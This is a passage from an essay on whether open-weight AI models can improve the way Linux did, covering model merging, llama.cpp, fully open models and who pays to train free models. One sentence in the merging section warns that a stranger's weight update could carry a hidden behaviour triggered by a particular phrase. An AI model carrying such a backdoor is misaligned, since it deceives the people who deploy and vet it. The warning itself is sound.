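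Cursor's case alone does not show that successful adapters tend to leave the shared base. Its new owner had one of the world's largest data centres and its own family of models, which gave Cursor an unusual opportunity to leave, and Cursor also had a political reason to stop using Kimi. Cognition has based three models in a row on Kimi, and Harvey has moved towards open models after years of renting proprietary ones. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch, but based the design on a DeepSeek model and used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin its post-training. It then released the weights, so other companies can build on Inkling too.

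A rich adapter nevertheless has more reason to leave the shared base than a rich user of Linux had. Google could have written its own operating system, but a slightly better one would not have won it many more searches. Customers of a programming tool notice when its model improves, so a better private base could win business from every rival still using the shared one. But the company must then pay for each new generation itself and keep up with the developers whose models it used to adapt. This has not yet looked easy, even with SpaceX's resources. In the results that Cognition published in November, Grok 4.7 scored 28.9% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 38.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, well below what Cognition had achieved by adapting Kimi K3.

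## Whether outside improvements can return to the shared model

Cognition made Kimi K3 much better at programming but kept the result to itself. Even if it had given its new weights to Moonshot, it is far from clear that Moonshot could have built them into the next Kimi. Linux, by contrast, was designed to take in outside work. A contribution usually arrives as a patch, a short text that lists the lines of source code to remove and their replacements. The maintainer of the affected part of the kernel can read the patch, ask for changes and try it on a test machine. Patches to different parts seldom interfere with each other, so maintainers can accept thousands of them for the new version that comes out every nine or ten weeks. If a patch causes trouble, they can remove it and leave the rest alone.

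Linux improves through use because people who run into a fault can often fix it for everyone. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD, which maintain the parts of the kernel that support their own hardware.

Reading the code does not catch everything. In 2024 a trusted contributor hid a back door in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. But once an engineer noticed that logins had become slightly slower, programmers could work out how the back door operated and remove it.

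### Pull requests and forks

A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into the original project. Nobel and colleagues argue that open weights allow neither true pull requests nor true forks. To offer an improvement with any confidence, a contributor must predict how it will affect the model's behaviour. They think this would require understanding the training data and experimenting with it, and most developers keep that data private. If a model uses the word "delve" too often, outsiders can guess which training texts caused this, but they cannot check, and may have to ask the developer for a lasting fix, as customers of a proprietary model would.

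Their argument about forks begins with training, which compresses an enormous body of text into a much smaller set of numbers and loses information, so nobody can recover the text from the weights. Apple could build its Darwin operating system on BSD because it had BSD's source code, but no engineer outside Meta, however skilled, could have built Llama 3 from the weights of Llama 2. Outsiders can fine-tune the old model, but they would have to redo their changes whenever the original developer released a better one.

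If this is right, an open-weight model is more like proprietary desktop software, such as Microsoft Word, than like Linux. Customers run Word on their own computers but cannot see its source code. Only a fully open model with no restrictions on use would be comparable to Linux.

The comparison with Word understates how much users can change an open-weight model. A law firm can make such a model better at contracts by training it on a few thousand of them, which it cannot do with Word. Weights are as unreadable as a compiled program, but people can modify them directly, as they do source code.

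Open weights also allow more of a fork than Nobel and colleagues suggest. Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION models specialise in South-East Asian languages. Sanders and Schneier (2026) recount in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the team trained its early versions from scratch but largely made the more recent ones by fine-tuning open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. If both companies stopped releasing models tomorrow, the team could go on training the last released versions with text it chose, but it could not repeat the original pretraining to undo a decision it disliked.

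The missing training data does less to explain why pull requests to a model's weights are hard to review. Even if a developer published all of it, nobody could tell what a proposed change to the weights would do by reading it. Voss agrees in *The Model You Cannot Fork* that users of open weights cannot rebuild a model, but adds that weights remain unreadable however openly a developer releases them. Publishing the data does let outsiders propose changes to the training recipe, but those changes take effect only when somebody next trains a model.

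### Why a weight update does not carry over like a patch

Low-rank adaptation, the method Harvey used, keeps a change to the weights small, so size is not the obstacle to returning it. A table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 update to *W* consists of two tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 65,536 entries, so the update stores 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as *W*. At two bytes per number, the update takes up about 260 kilobytes and *W* about 34 megabytes.

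The adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *BA* is the product of the thin tables. Training adjusted *B* and *A* to correct this particular *W*, in a model whose other layers depend on particular signals being in particular places. A successor has a different table, *W*′, and its signals may be in different places.

A layer with only two inputs and two units shows what can go wrong. In the old base, unit 1 responds to dates in a contract and unit 2 to names. A lawyer wants the model to give more weight to dates, so the update adds the date signal to unit 1 a second time. In the successor, unit 1 responds to names and unit 2 to dates, so the same update would add the date signal to the unit for names.

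| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old base, *W* | date | name |
| Old base with the update, *W* + *BA* | 2 × date | name |
| Successor, *W*′ | name | date |
| Successor with the same update, *W*′ + *BA* | name + date | date |
| Successor with the update moved to the right unit | name | 2 × date |

Adding the old update to the successor mixes dates into the unit that the later layers use for names, instead of strengthening the unit that responds to dates. Real layers have thousands of units, and two separately trained models differ in much more than the order of their units.

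A Linux patch can also fail to fit a new kernel, but the failure is usually visible. If someone has rewritten the surrounding lines, the tool that applies the patch reports a conflict, or the compiler stops with an error. A programmer can then read both versions, see what the patch was for and rewrite it. Contributors can avoid most of this work by getting the patch accepted upstream, as with the printer fix. A weight update fails visibly only when the new tables have different dimensions, because the addition is then impossible. When the dimensions match, the computer adds the numbers without an error, and only testing will show whether the model has got worse.

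Researchers have found ways to transfer some updates between models. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes "re-basin", which looks for a reordering of one model's units that lines them up with the other's, then uses it to transfer the update. In the example above, the reordering would swap the units back. The method needs no retraining or extra data. If the models have different numbers of layers, the paper suggests removing layers from the deeper model or repeating the last layer of the shallower one.

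Reordering may be unnecessary if the two bases are closely related. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) subtracts the original weights of one version of a model from its fine-tuned weights and adds the difference to another version. This often worked about as well as fine-tuning the other version directly. For example, the difference from Llama 3.1 enabled the base Llama 3.0 to follow instructions, and the difference from 3.0 did the same for 3.1. The units of the two models must therefore still have corresponded fairly well. Developers who adapt a supplier's model might avoid a good deal of retraining this way when the supplier issues modest updates. The method would help much less when the supplier starts again with a larger model, which is when the old adaptation is most likely to fall behind.

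### Combining models that share a base

Outsiders can also combine several adaptations of the same base, which is the nearest thing to merging many people's patches. In task arithmetic, a common method, each adaptation counts as a set of changes to the base. If *θ*₀ stands for all the weights of the base and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ for those of two fine-tuned versions, the merged model is

*θ*₀ + *λ*[(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀) + (*θ*₂ − *θ*₀)],

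where *λ* controls how strongly the changes apply. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a legal version and 0.46 in a programming version. The changes are +0.06 and −0.04. With *λ* at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.51, so most of what each version changed here has gone. Merging can still work because a model has billions of weights, and changes made for different tasks often leave each other mostly alone. It works best among descendants of one base because their units still have roughly the same roles.

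More elaborate methods are designed to reduce the conflicts. TIES-Merging, for example, discards the smallest changes and then, for each weight, keeps only the changes in the prevailing direction.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that merging can preserve most of each model's ability on many language tasks. It does so most consistently when the models are similar in size and the tasks are related. According to the survey, a merged model may also give unreliable estimates of how likely its answers are to be correct, even when the answers are as accurate as before.

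A community like Linux's would have the harder task of combining whatever models strangers offer into one better than any of them. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with four model families, twelve fine-tuned versions of each base model and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and every individual version. TIES-Merging and four other sophisticated methods gave no gains and, when poorly tuned, made models worse. The study calls such improvement difficult but not impossible, and suggests that people could fine-tune their models with later merging in mind.

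So weight changes can sometimes return to a shared model, contrary to the strongest reading of Nobel and colleagues. But they are harder to vet than code contributions. A maintainer who accepts a printer driver has little reason to worry that it will break the network code, but a merge that improves a model's legal work may damage its arithmetic, and the maintainer can find out only by testing everything that matters. An update from a stranger could also contain a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain phrase.

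Hobbyists and researchers have merged models on a large scale. Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025), in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, studied the models that 1,829 contributors had submitted to Hugging Face's public leaderboard. By the end of the period they studied, merged models were almost as numerous as chat models. Some people merged models that were themselves merges, so contributions did accumulate, but the average score of merged models started high and did not rise much. Linux's version history records who wrote each line, whereas Vake and colleagues could not tell whose work had produced which gain in a merged model. They therefore had to leave merges out when they measured how much the community had improved each base.

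The remaining fine-tuned models improved in a burst after each release. Within days, contributors had raised the average benchmark score of the smallest Llama 3 by more than 10%. They seemed to exhaust most of the useful approaches in about a month, then shifted much of their attention to the next model from a popular developer. Most of the work came from individuals or closed teams, and the 200 most active contributors made about half of the models.

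Those figures mostly describe small models up to 2024, and leaderboard scores can rise without much gain in practical use. A well-funded company can keep improving a base for longer. Cognition got its largest gain from Kimi K3 about four months after Moonshot published the weights. Neither the community's work nor Cognition's became part of a common version that everyone then built on. When Meta or Moonshot releases its next model, the community starts its improvements over.

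### Methods and data

Knowledge returns to the original developers more easily than weights do. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes an example in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. In 2024 he and his colleagues set out to beat Meta's own post-training of Llama 3, starting from Meta's base model. They produced Tülu 3, and their paper introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for rewarding a model when a computer can confirm that its answer is right, such as the solution to a sum. Because they published the recipe, Meta and everyone else could use it on their next models, whatever the architecture.

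Developers can reuse datasets just as easily. The team behind Apertus, the Swiss national model, trained it partly on widely used public collections such as FineWeb2. Sanders and Schneier report that the team also rechecked the original websites and removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had since opted out of AI training. Although Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B could not have been merged with Apertus, the team used it to improve Apertus in post-training by having it grade how well Apertus followed a charter of Swiss civic principles.

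A developer who reads about a better training method must still pay for the training, whereas a Linux maintainer who accepts a pull request receives the finished improvement.

### llama.cpp

The software that runs open models has developed much more like Linux. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which let people run Meta's first Llama models on ordinary computers. Meta's own code was written for expensive Nvidia graphics chips. Gerganov stored each weight in as few as four bits, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took up about 3.5 gigabytes and could fit in a laptop's memory. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now rely on his work.

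*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined all 7,681 pull requests that the project accepted in its first three years. By March 2026, outsiders had helped extend the project from one type of processor to 17 kinds of hardware support, and from Llama to 104 model families. A faster routine for a certain chip can speed up many models, including models trained later.

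The companies that make the models do little of this work. Lee and colleagues found that in the 69 model families with at least five accepted pull requests, the typical model owner had written none of the pull requests for its own family. Owners wrote 6.7% of the changes overall, while the project's core team wrote 34.4% and people of unknown affiliation wrote 30.2%. The community is therefore doing free work for model companies, much as if volunteers wrote Intel's Linux drivers.

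Hardware manufacturers are more active, for the same reason that Intel and AMD contribute to Linux. Nvidia's staff wrote about half of the recent changes to llama.cpp's support for Vulkan, a programming interface that works with many makers' graphics chips. One of those changes added support for a feature that only Nvidia's hardware has, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers' chips could follow. AMD and the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads have instead written thin layers of code that let their chips use routines written for Nvidia's chips.

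Individuals submitted about 65% of llama.cpp's accepted pull requests in its early months but only about 30% by 2026. Lee and colleagues see this as part of a shift of control towards hardware makers, the core team and Hugging Face, which hired that team in February 2026. The falling share of individuals is weak evidence of such a shift on its own, because companies also came to write most of Linux without any one of them gaining control. A better reason for concern is that llama.cpp's leading maintainers joined a single company, whereas Torvalds works for a foundation that many rival companies support.

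Nvidia now owns all of Hugging Face, which had once reportedly refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia so that no single investor could dominate it. The maintainers who decide what goes into llama.cpp, including changes that help AMD compete, now presumably work for Nvidia. If Nvidia favoured its own chips, AMD and others could protect themselves by forking llama.cpp, because it consists of source code and keeps its permissive MIT licence.

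### Fully open models

Fully open models remove the obstacle that Nobel and colleagues stress most, since outsiders can study the data and change any step of the training. If missing data were the main reason that improvements do not return to the shared model, these models should have attracted contributors as Linux did.

Ai2's OLMo is the best-known series. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports large gains over Olmo 2. After the first stage of pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 48.4 in mathematics, up from 33.2 for its predecessor, and 29.8 in programming, up from 16.0. Its general knowledge score was about the same. The Olmo team credits the gains largely to its own decision to use more scientific and technical data.

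The next model drew more on outside ideas. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) replaced part of the Transformer design with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Other open models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-H, had already combined Transformer and recurrent layers. The hybrid scored 55.1 in mathematics and 32.4 in programming, while the smallest Olmo 3 scored 54.6 and 30.9 with the same amount of training.

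Lambert values Olmo mainly as research infrastructure. Because everything is public, a graduate student can change one part and see what happens, and many now do. They mostly send back published findings, which the Olmo team can use if it has time. Lambert also thinks fully open recipes for post-training are falling further behind those of the leading companies.

The series has depended heavily on a few employees. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* counts at least ten people who left Ai2 for Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo effort. A Linux maintainer who changes jobs can usually keep maintaining Linux, since many employers use it and want a say in it. Ai2 had to rebuild its team, and Iz Beltagy, an original member, returned to lead the research (Ai2's *OMAI compute now live*). On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five new base models,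 the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. Its *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a way to study how models learn when computing power is limited.

Marin, an open laboratory that trains models from scratch, comes closest to accepting pull requests for a model. It publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works, and invites anyone to try a new architecture, training method, dataset or test. A successful proposal changes the recipe, which benefits the next model trained with it. This takes much longer and costs much more than improving Linux. A Linux maintainer can test a printer driver in minutes, but Marin has to train at least a small model to learn whether a new dataset helps. There is also little for outside contributors to do during the final run. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one person kept the 32-billion-parameter model's 2025 training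 run going on most days.

AI has also made small contributions less valuable. Marin accepts code written with AI agents, but not changes that an agent produced in one attempt, because the maintainers' own agents could produce them too. Much of Linux's advantage came from thousands of people each fixing something the maintainers had no time for. If agents can do most of that work, a project needs fewer outsiders to write code, though it still needs them to find faults that only show up in use.

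Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year but has weaknesses on important tasks. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive documents, a newsroom in Basel uses it to search parliamentary transcripts, and medical researchers have built on it. About 20 research staff did most of the work on the first version, and about 80 other people made smaller contributions. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that supports the project, announced hackathons where outside developers could try the model and suggest improvements for later versions.

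Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, said that it incorporated feedback from the first release (EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026)), but did not say which improvements came from it. Most of the change came from the Swiss team's own further training. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the new models as the old ones pretrained further, the smaller on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion. This continuity should make it easier to carry over adaptations of the first version, as with Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Apertus 2, which the team plans to train at a larger scale, will probably break this continuity.

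The team has since found a more regular way to learn from users. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton, which sells private email and other services, began offering Apertus 1.5 in its AI assistant, Lumo. Users can choose to send feedback on its answers, which the Apertus researchers will use to develop the model further. Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, told Netzwoche that feedback from real use was the one thing open models had lacked (*Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

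Schlag's remark suggests that proprietary models may benefit more from their users than open ones do, the reverse of what the Linux analogy implies. A company that runs a proprietary assistant can see when customers reject an answer or ask again, and may be able to train the next version on what it learns. The developer of an open model sees nothing when people run it on their own computers. Many of them choose it for privacy, which also keeps their experience from improving the model. Proton's users can help with the next Apertus only if they volunteer, and even then the Swiss team must do the training.

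## Who pays for a model that anyone can copy

A company can afford to give away a small improvement to Linux, like the printer fix, even if every rival copies it. The developer of an open-weight model must pay for a whole training run, and for another when the model falls behind, while rivals who download the weights pay none of the training cost.

### Why companies pay for Linux

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole examined this puzzle for software in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). They thought individual programmers contributed partly because good public work impressed their peers and future employers. A company could profit from releasing its code if it sold a complement, a product that people buy more of when another becomes cheaper. Lerner and Tirole compared this to giving away razors to sell more blades. The company should release the code if the extra profit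 on the complement exceeds the profit it gives up on the code. They expected releasing code to appeal most to a company that had fallen behind the leader or was too small to compete, because it had little profit to give up.

The programmer Joel Spolsky turned the same idea into business advice in 2002, writing that smart companies try to make their products' complements into cheap commodities. He argued that IBM supported open source because customers who paid less for software had more to spend on IBM's consultants.

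Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the cost and value of open-source software in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They used scans of companies' software and of public websites to identify the open-source packages companies relied on. They then used the number of lines in each package to estimate how long it would take to write, and priced that time at programmers' wages. Writing all the widely used packages once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own copy, the total would be about $8.8 trillion. They found that 5% of the developers had created 96% of this value.

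The larger figure surely overstates what companies would lose without open source, since most would buy proprietary software rather than write their own. But even a hundredth of it, $88 billion, is 21 times the cost of writing the code. Contributors evidently keep paying for open-source software even though they receive only a small part of its value. They can afford to because many companies share the cost over many years.

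### A thousand improvements and one training run

Suppose a shared operating system needs a thousand improvements. Each costs $100,000 and is worth $150,000 to some company, so that company gains $50,000 by paying for it. Companies pay for all thousand, at a total cost of $100 million, without anyone having to organise the funding.

Now suppose a shared model needs one training run, which also costs $100 million. Eight companies would each gain $20 million from it, or $160 million in all. No single company will pay for the run alone, because it would lose $80 million.

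If a project costs *C* and is worth *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on to the companies that could use it, one of them will pay for it alone when the largest *v* exceeds *C*. If *C* lies between the largest *v* and the sum of the *v*s, the project is worth doing for the companies as a group, but no single company will fund it. Linux mostly avoids this problem because a user can fund any small improvement that is worth more to it than it costs. Pretraining cannot be divided this way, since a thousandth of a training run is no use to anyone.

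If the eight companies pooled their money, each would pay $12.5 million and come out $7.5 million ahead. But a company that stayed out would get the released model for free and gain the full $20 million. If three stayed out, the other five would have to pay $20 million each and gain nothing, so the pool would probably collapse. An agreement that took effect only if all eight signed would help, though the rivals would still have to agree on what to train.

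A government could pay instead, using taxes. So could a company that sells something people use with the model, such as chips. If the free model led customers to buy $300 million more of the company's chips, and half of that was profit, the company could pay for the whole $100 million training run and still make $50 million.

Whoever pays for a model must also decide whether to release it. The training money has already been spent by then, so the owner compares the extra profit it expects in the rest of its business if it releases the weights with the profit it would make by remaining the only seller. A developer that is behind its competitors would earn little as the only seller. It would earn more if it caught up, so a company that releases one good model may well keep the weights of its next one private.

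### Chips, consulting and clouds

RedMonk calls open weights a tactic rather than a business model, and most of the companies that fund them sell something else. Nvidia benefits from almost any popular free model, even those it did not fund. The announcement of Kimi K3 pushed Nvidia's share price down, but Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) then pointed out that running the model's most capable version takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars. Nvidia also trains its own open models, the Nemotron series, and can cover their cost with the profit on its hardware.

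The computer scientist Yoav Artzi suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that Nvidia also has a defensive motive. Its biggest customers can afford to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do. Nvidia is safer if many companies train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. But proprietary developers also use huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and if a free model ruined them, Nvidia would lose some of its largest orders. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep open models competitive but less reason to make them the best.

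IBM can recover the cost of its small Granite models through consulting and software, and customers that rely on Granite are more closely tied to IBM. Google and Meta have had advertising profits to draw on, though Meta now also sells access to its best models. Alibaba and Google use their models to attract customers to their cloud services.

Microsoft has another reason to want good open models. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that the leading AI developers are moving into the products that software companies sell. A software company can better resist these developers if it has a competitive model of its own choosing. Microsoft made its public case for open models in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s.

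### Amazon's reversal

In December 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told analysts that open models were costly to develop and often had no obvious source of income. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he said.

Amazon was then offering customers something between a rented model and an open one. Its new Nova Forge service gave them access to partly trained versions of Amazon's Nova models and let them mix their own data into the training at an early stage. Amazon (2025) called this "open training" and argued that it was safer than training an open-weight model further without its original data, which could damage basic abilities such as following instructions.

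During 2026 Amazon began withdrawing most of its Nova models and concentrating on a single new model, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. It released that model, Ergo, with its weights on 1 December. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. The licence lets companies run, alter and redistribute it for free, including in commercial products, if they follow an acceptable-use policy (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*).

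Amazon (2026) reported that customers said open weights gave them control of their AI, whether they wanted to run a model on their own hardware or train it on their own data. Amazon also said that customers particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American company (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*).

Amazon will probably earn back the cost of Ergo by charging customers to run it on Amazon's chips. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens, or fragments of text, per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, and 2,200 on a new system that adds a second kind of chip. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face for free, but many customers will probably pay Amazon to run the model because Amazon designed it and the hardware to work together. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubt about how easy Ergo will be to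 run elsewhere at first.

Amazon also had little to lose by releasing Ergo. Peter DeSantis, who leads its work on models and chips, admitted that Ergo was not quite as good as the latest proprietary models, and Amazon already earns money by renting out models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even without outside customers, Ergo has some value to Amazon, whose engineers use it when speed or cost matters most.

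*Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes a race to sell businesses far cheaper AI, which Amazon joined with Ergo. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. Kimi K3 cost $3 and $15 when it was announced. A job with five million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $8 with Ergo and $30 with K3. The saving per finished task may be much smaller, because models need different numbers of tokens to do the same work. On Amazon's own programming test, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1.58.

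Ergo shows that a cloud company can come to see a large open model as worth paying for. This does not quite contradict Garman's remark, which makes sense for a company that has only the model to sell. It is harder to predict whether Amazon will release Ergo's successor, especially if that model is good enough to sell at a high price.

### Investors and the Chinese state

Moonshot has no chip or advertising business to support it. In the spring of 2026 it raised about $2 billion from investors at a valuation of $20 billion, when its subscriptions and paid access were bringing in a little over $200 million a year (Trend Hunter's *Moonshot AI Raises $2B for Its Kimi K2.6 Product* (2026)). Investors who pay a hundred times a company's annual revenue expect it to earn far more. In July Moonshot told them it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months.

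Giving the weights away made sense for Moonshot while few people had heard of it. Lambert, who has visited several Chinese AI companies, thinks they first released their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants its models, so it gives up little by letting others serve customers it would have had to turn away. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of announcing K3.

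The Chinese state pays part of the cost. According to RedMonk, an $8 billion national fund for the AI industry helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of GLM. In Stratechery, Thompson describes the state's motive in Spolsky's terms. China leads in manufacturing and is strong in robotics, and cheap AI makes both more valuable. He points out that Xi Jinping linked openness to AI's move into the physical world when he endorsed open-source AI in a speech in July 2026. Cheap models also reduce the profits of American developers. Lambert expects China to seek wide use first and profits later, as it did with cars and solar panels.

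Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is deliberate policy. Artzi thinks a Chinese industrial policy for open models is likely, but warns that nobody can fully separate the companies' own choices from the effects of state support. If the support is large and lasting, competitors elsewhere could build on Chinese models for years without anyone finding a commercial way to pay for them. Those competitors would also depend on the Chinese government, which could change its policy.

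### Licences and delays

Developers that have little else to sell have begun to charge some users of their open models. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a business that offers models as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose, if the business and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and does not claim that the licence is open source.

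Moonshot's main condition for large users of the original K2 was that they display its name. The K3 condition falls most heavily on cloud companies, which could otherwise collect most of the revenue from a model they had not paid to train. It also gives a company like Amazon another reason to have its own model.

Alibaba divides its users by the size of model they need. The open-source licence on the smaller Qwen 3.8-Max encourages developers to get used to Qwen, while the restrictions on the larger one protect Alibaba's sales of access through its cloud. Alibaba had kept its largest models proprietary until the summer of 2026, and Thompson suspects that it released this one because of Xi's speech. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, gives the commercial explanation that Alibaba's proprietary models were not good enough to compete with the best American ones.

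A developer can also announce a model, sell access to it and publish the weights later. If a model earned $1 million a day while its developer was the only seller, an 11-day delay, as with K3, would bring in $11 million. A 100-day delay would bring in $100 million, enough to pay for the training run in the earlier example. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days, while American ones have often waited 100 or more. It thinks developers once waited mainly to finish safety checks but now do so mostly for commercial reasons.

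Companies that profit from products used alongside a model can offer the model on simpler terms. The Linux Foundation wrote its OpenMDW licence to cover everything in a model release, because software licences fit weights and data poorly. The licence imposes no charge. Nvidia already uses it for 19 models, and IBM uses it too. The dispute over whether the Open Source Initiative should approve it is about its definitions and the events that trigger certain terms. The first version, for instance, ended the rights of anyone who sued claiming that the model infringed a patent or copyright. RedMonk thinks these concerns could still defeat the application. If they did, Nvidia's models would remain free to use, but companies that accept only approved licences would have to examine this one for themselves.

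### What happened when software companies restricted their licences

Three well-known software companies had already tried to stop others from profiting from their open code. MongoDB, which makes a database, was the first to do so. In October 2018 it adopted a licence that required anyone selling the database as a service to publish the source code of the entire service. It asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence but withdrew the request in March 2019. By then Amazon had launched its own database that worked with programs written for MongoDB, and some versions of Linux had stopped including MongoDB's software. MongoDB's annual revenue still rose from roughly $270 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later.

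Elastic's revenue more than doubled in the four years after it restricted its licence in 2021, despite competition from Amazon's fork, OpenSearch. In 2024 Elastic again offered its code under an open-source licence, and its founder, Shay Banon, said the restriction had worked because Amazon was by then committed to its own version. Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation the next month. The 2021 restriction had therefore left the industry with two competing open-source programs.

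In 2023, HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence to forbid competitors from building rival products on it, although each version would become open source after four years. The companies behind OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, pledged to pay about 18 full-time developers for five years. At $200,000 a year each, that would cost $18 million, which several companies could easily share. In April 2024, eight months after the licence change, IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion.

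Restricting a licence therefore did not ruin any of the three, and it may have helped them. But Amazon and the OpenTofu companies could protect themselves because they already had working code and needed only programmers to continue it. AI companies that dislike K3's licence can keep using an older Kimi, but to continue the series they would have to pay for the next training run, so Moonshot has much less to fear from a fork than HashiCorp had. Moonshot is in greater danger of losing users to a different free model, because most of them could switch more easily than a company could replace its database.

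### Whether free models would starve frontier research of capital

If open models take customers from proprietary ones, they may reduce the money available for the research that both depend on. Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this argument in a post about Kimi K3 on X on 17 July 2026. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex" (capital spending). onusoz (2026) reposted the full text two days later, commenting sarcastically that cartels are the best way to speed up progress.

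Lambert explained how this would happen, which Ball had not. A strong free model forces proprietary developers to lower their prices, leaving them less profit to put into the next model. Investors also expect these developers to be worth less in the long run and so provide less money, which matters a great deal to companies that still rely on raising funds.

Ball expected that if open models dominated, the state would end up providing AI as a public good, which he called "full AI communism". He said supporters of open models had lobbied him while he was in government for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models there and give them away. Ball's employer, OpenAI, would lose from cheap competition, but thezvi observes that his view was consistent with what he wrote before joining the company. He had also worked on the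 government's policy in favour of open models.

Wing's *Kimi* (2026), a note by a venture-capital firm, gives a rough estimate of how much money open models could shift away from model developers. It estimates that gross profit is more than 80% of revenue for proprietary developers selling access to their models, and 40% to 45% for companies serving open models. If the market for running models reaches $250 billion a year by 2030, the difference of about 35 percentage points would be worth roughly $90 billion a year, which Wing expects to move from model developers to suppliers of computing.

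That estimate assumes that customers would spend as much as before. A service that costs $20 to run sells for $100 at an 80% margin, but for only about $35 at a 42.5% margin. Most of what the developer loses would at first go to the customer, who saves $65. Total spending would stay the same only if customers used nearly three times as much AI. They might well do so, but then the suppliers of computing would earn much more, and some of them train open models.

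Thompson responds to the fear of free models by arguing that each answer still costs money to produce, and he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic can probably produce answers of a given quality more cheaply than anyone else. In his example, three suppliers of a commodity can each make ten units, at $10, $15 and $20 a unit respectively. If buyers want 25 units at $20, all three must produce, and the price settles at about $20. The cheapest supplier earns $10 on each unit, the second earns $5 and the third earns nothing. An open model that is expensive to run would be like the third supplier. It would limit the price, but a more efficient developer would still make a profit.

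Those profits must still cover the cost of training. Thompson expects they will, because he thinks the market for running models will grow faster than training costs, so developers can earn less on each answer but sell many more. He gives no cost figures, and if training costs grew faster than use, lower margins would do the harm Ball fears. Thompson also thinks much of the leading developers' current profit comes from the shortage of computing power and would shrink even without open models.

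continuouswritting replies in *Open-source communism* that Google and Microsoft have long paid for programming languages that anyone can use, and had no trouble raising money. This shows that a company can profit from what others build on a free product. But a programming language costs far less to develop than a frontier model, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a company could profit from a free frontier model in the same way. thezvi objects similarly to the comparison with Android, doubting that the approach would make financial sense at the present level of spending on AI.

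The evidence so far favours a weaker version of Ball's argument. Technology shares fell after K3's announcement, and an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* said that capable open models would put pressure on the leading developers' prices. Yet according to Todd's figures, those developers' revenue had been growing faster than ever while open models gained users. Lambert accepts that open models will slow investment somewhat, but doubts that they will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He thinks slower progress at the frontier would be good for society, because people would have more time to deal with new abilities and more companies could use existing ones.

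Slower progress at the frontier might also slow the development of open models. Artzi notes that, to the extent that open-model developers distil proprietary models, they rely on training that the proprietary companies paid for. If open models took too much of those companies' income, the companies would have less to spend on training, and open-model developers would have less to copy.

### Public money

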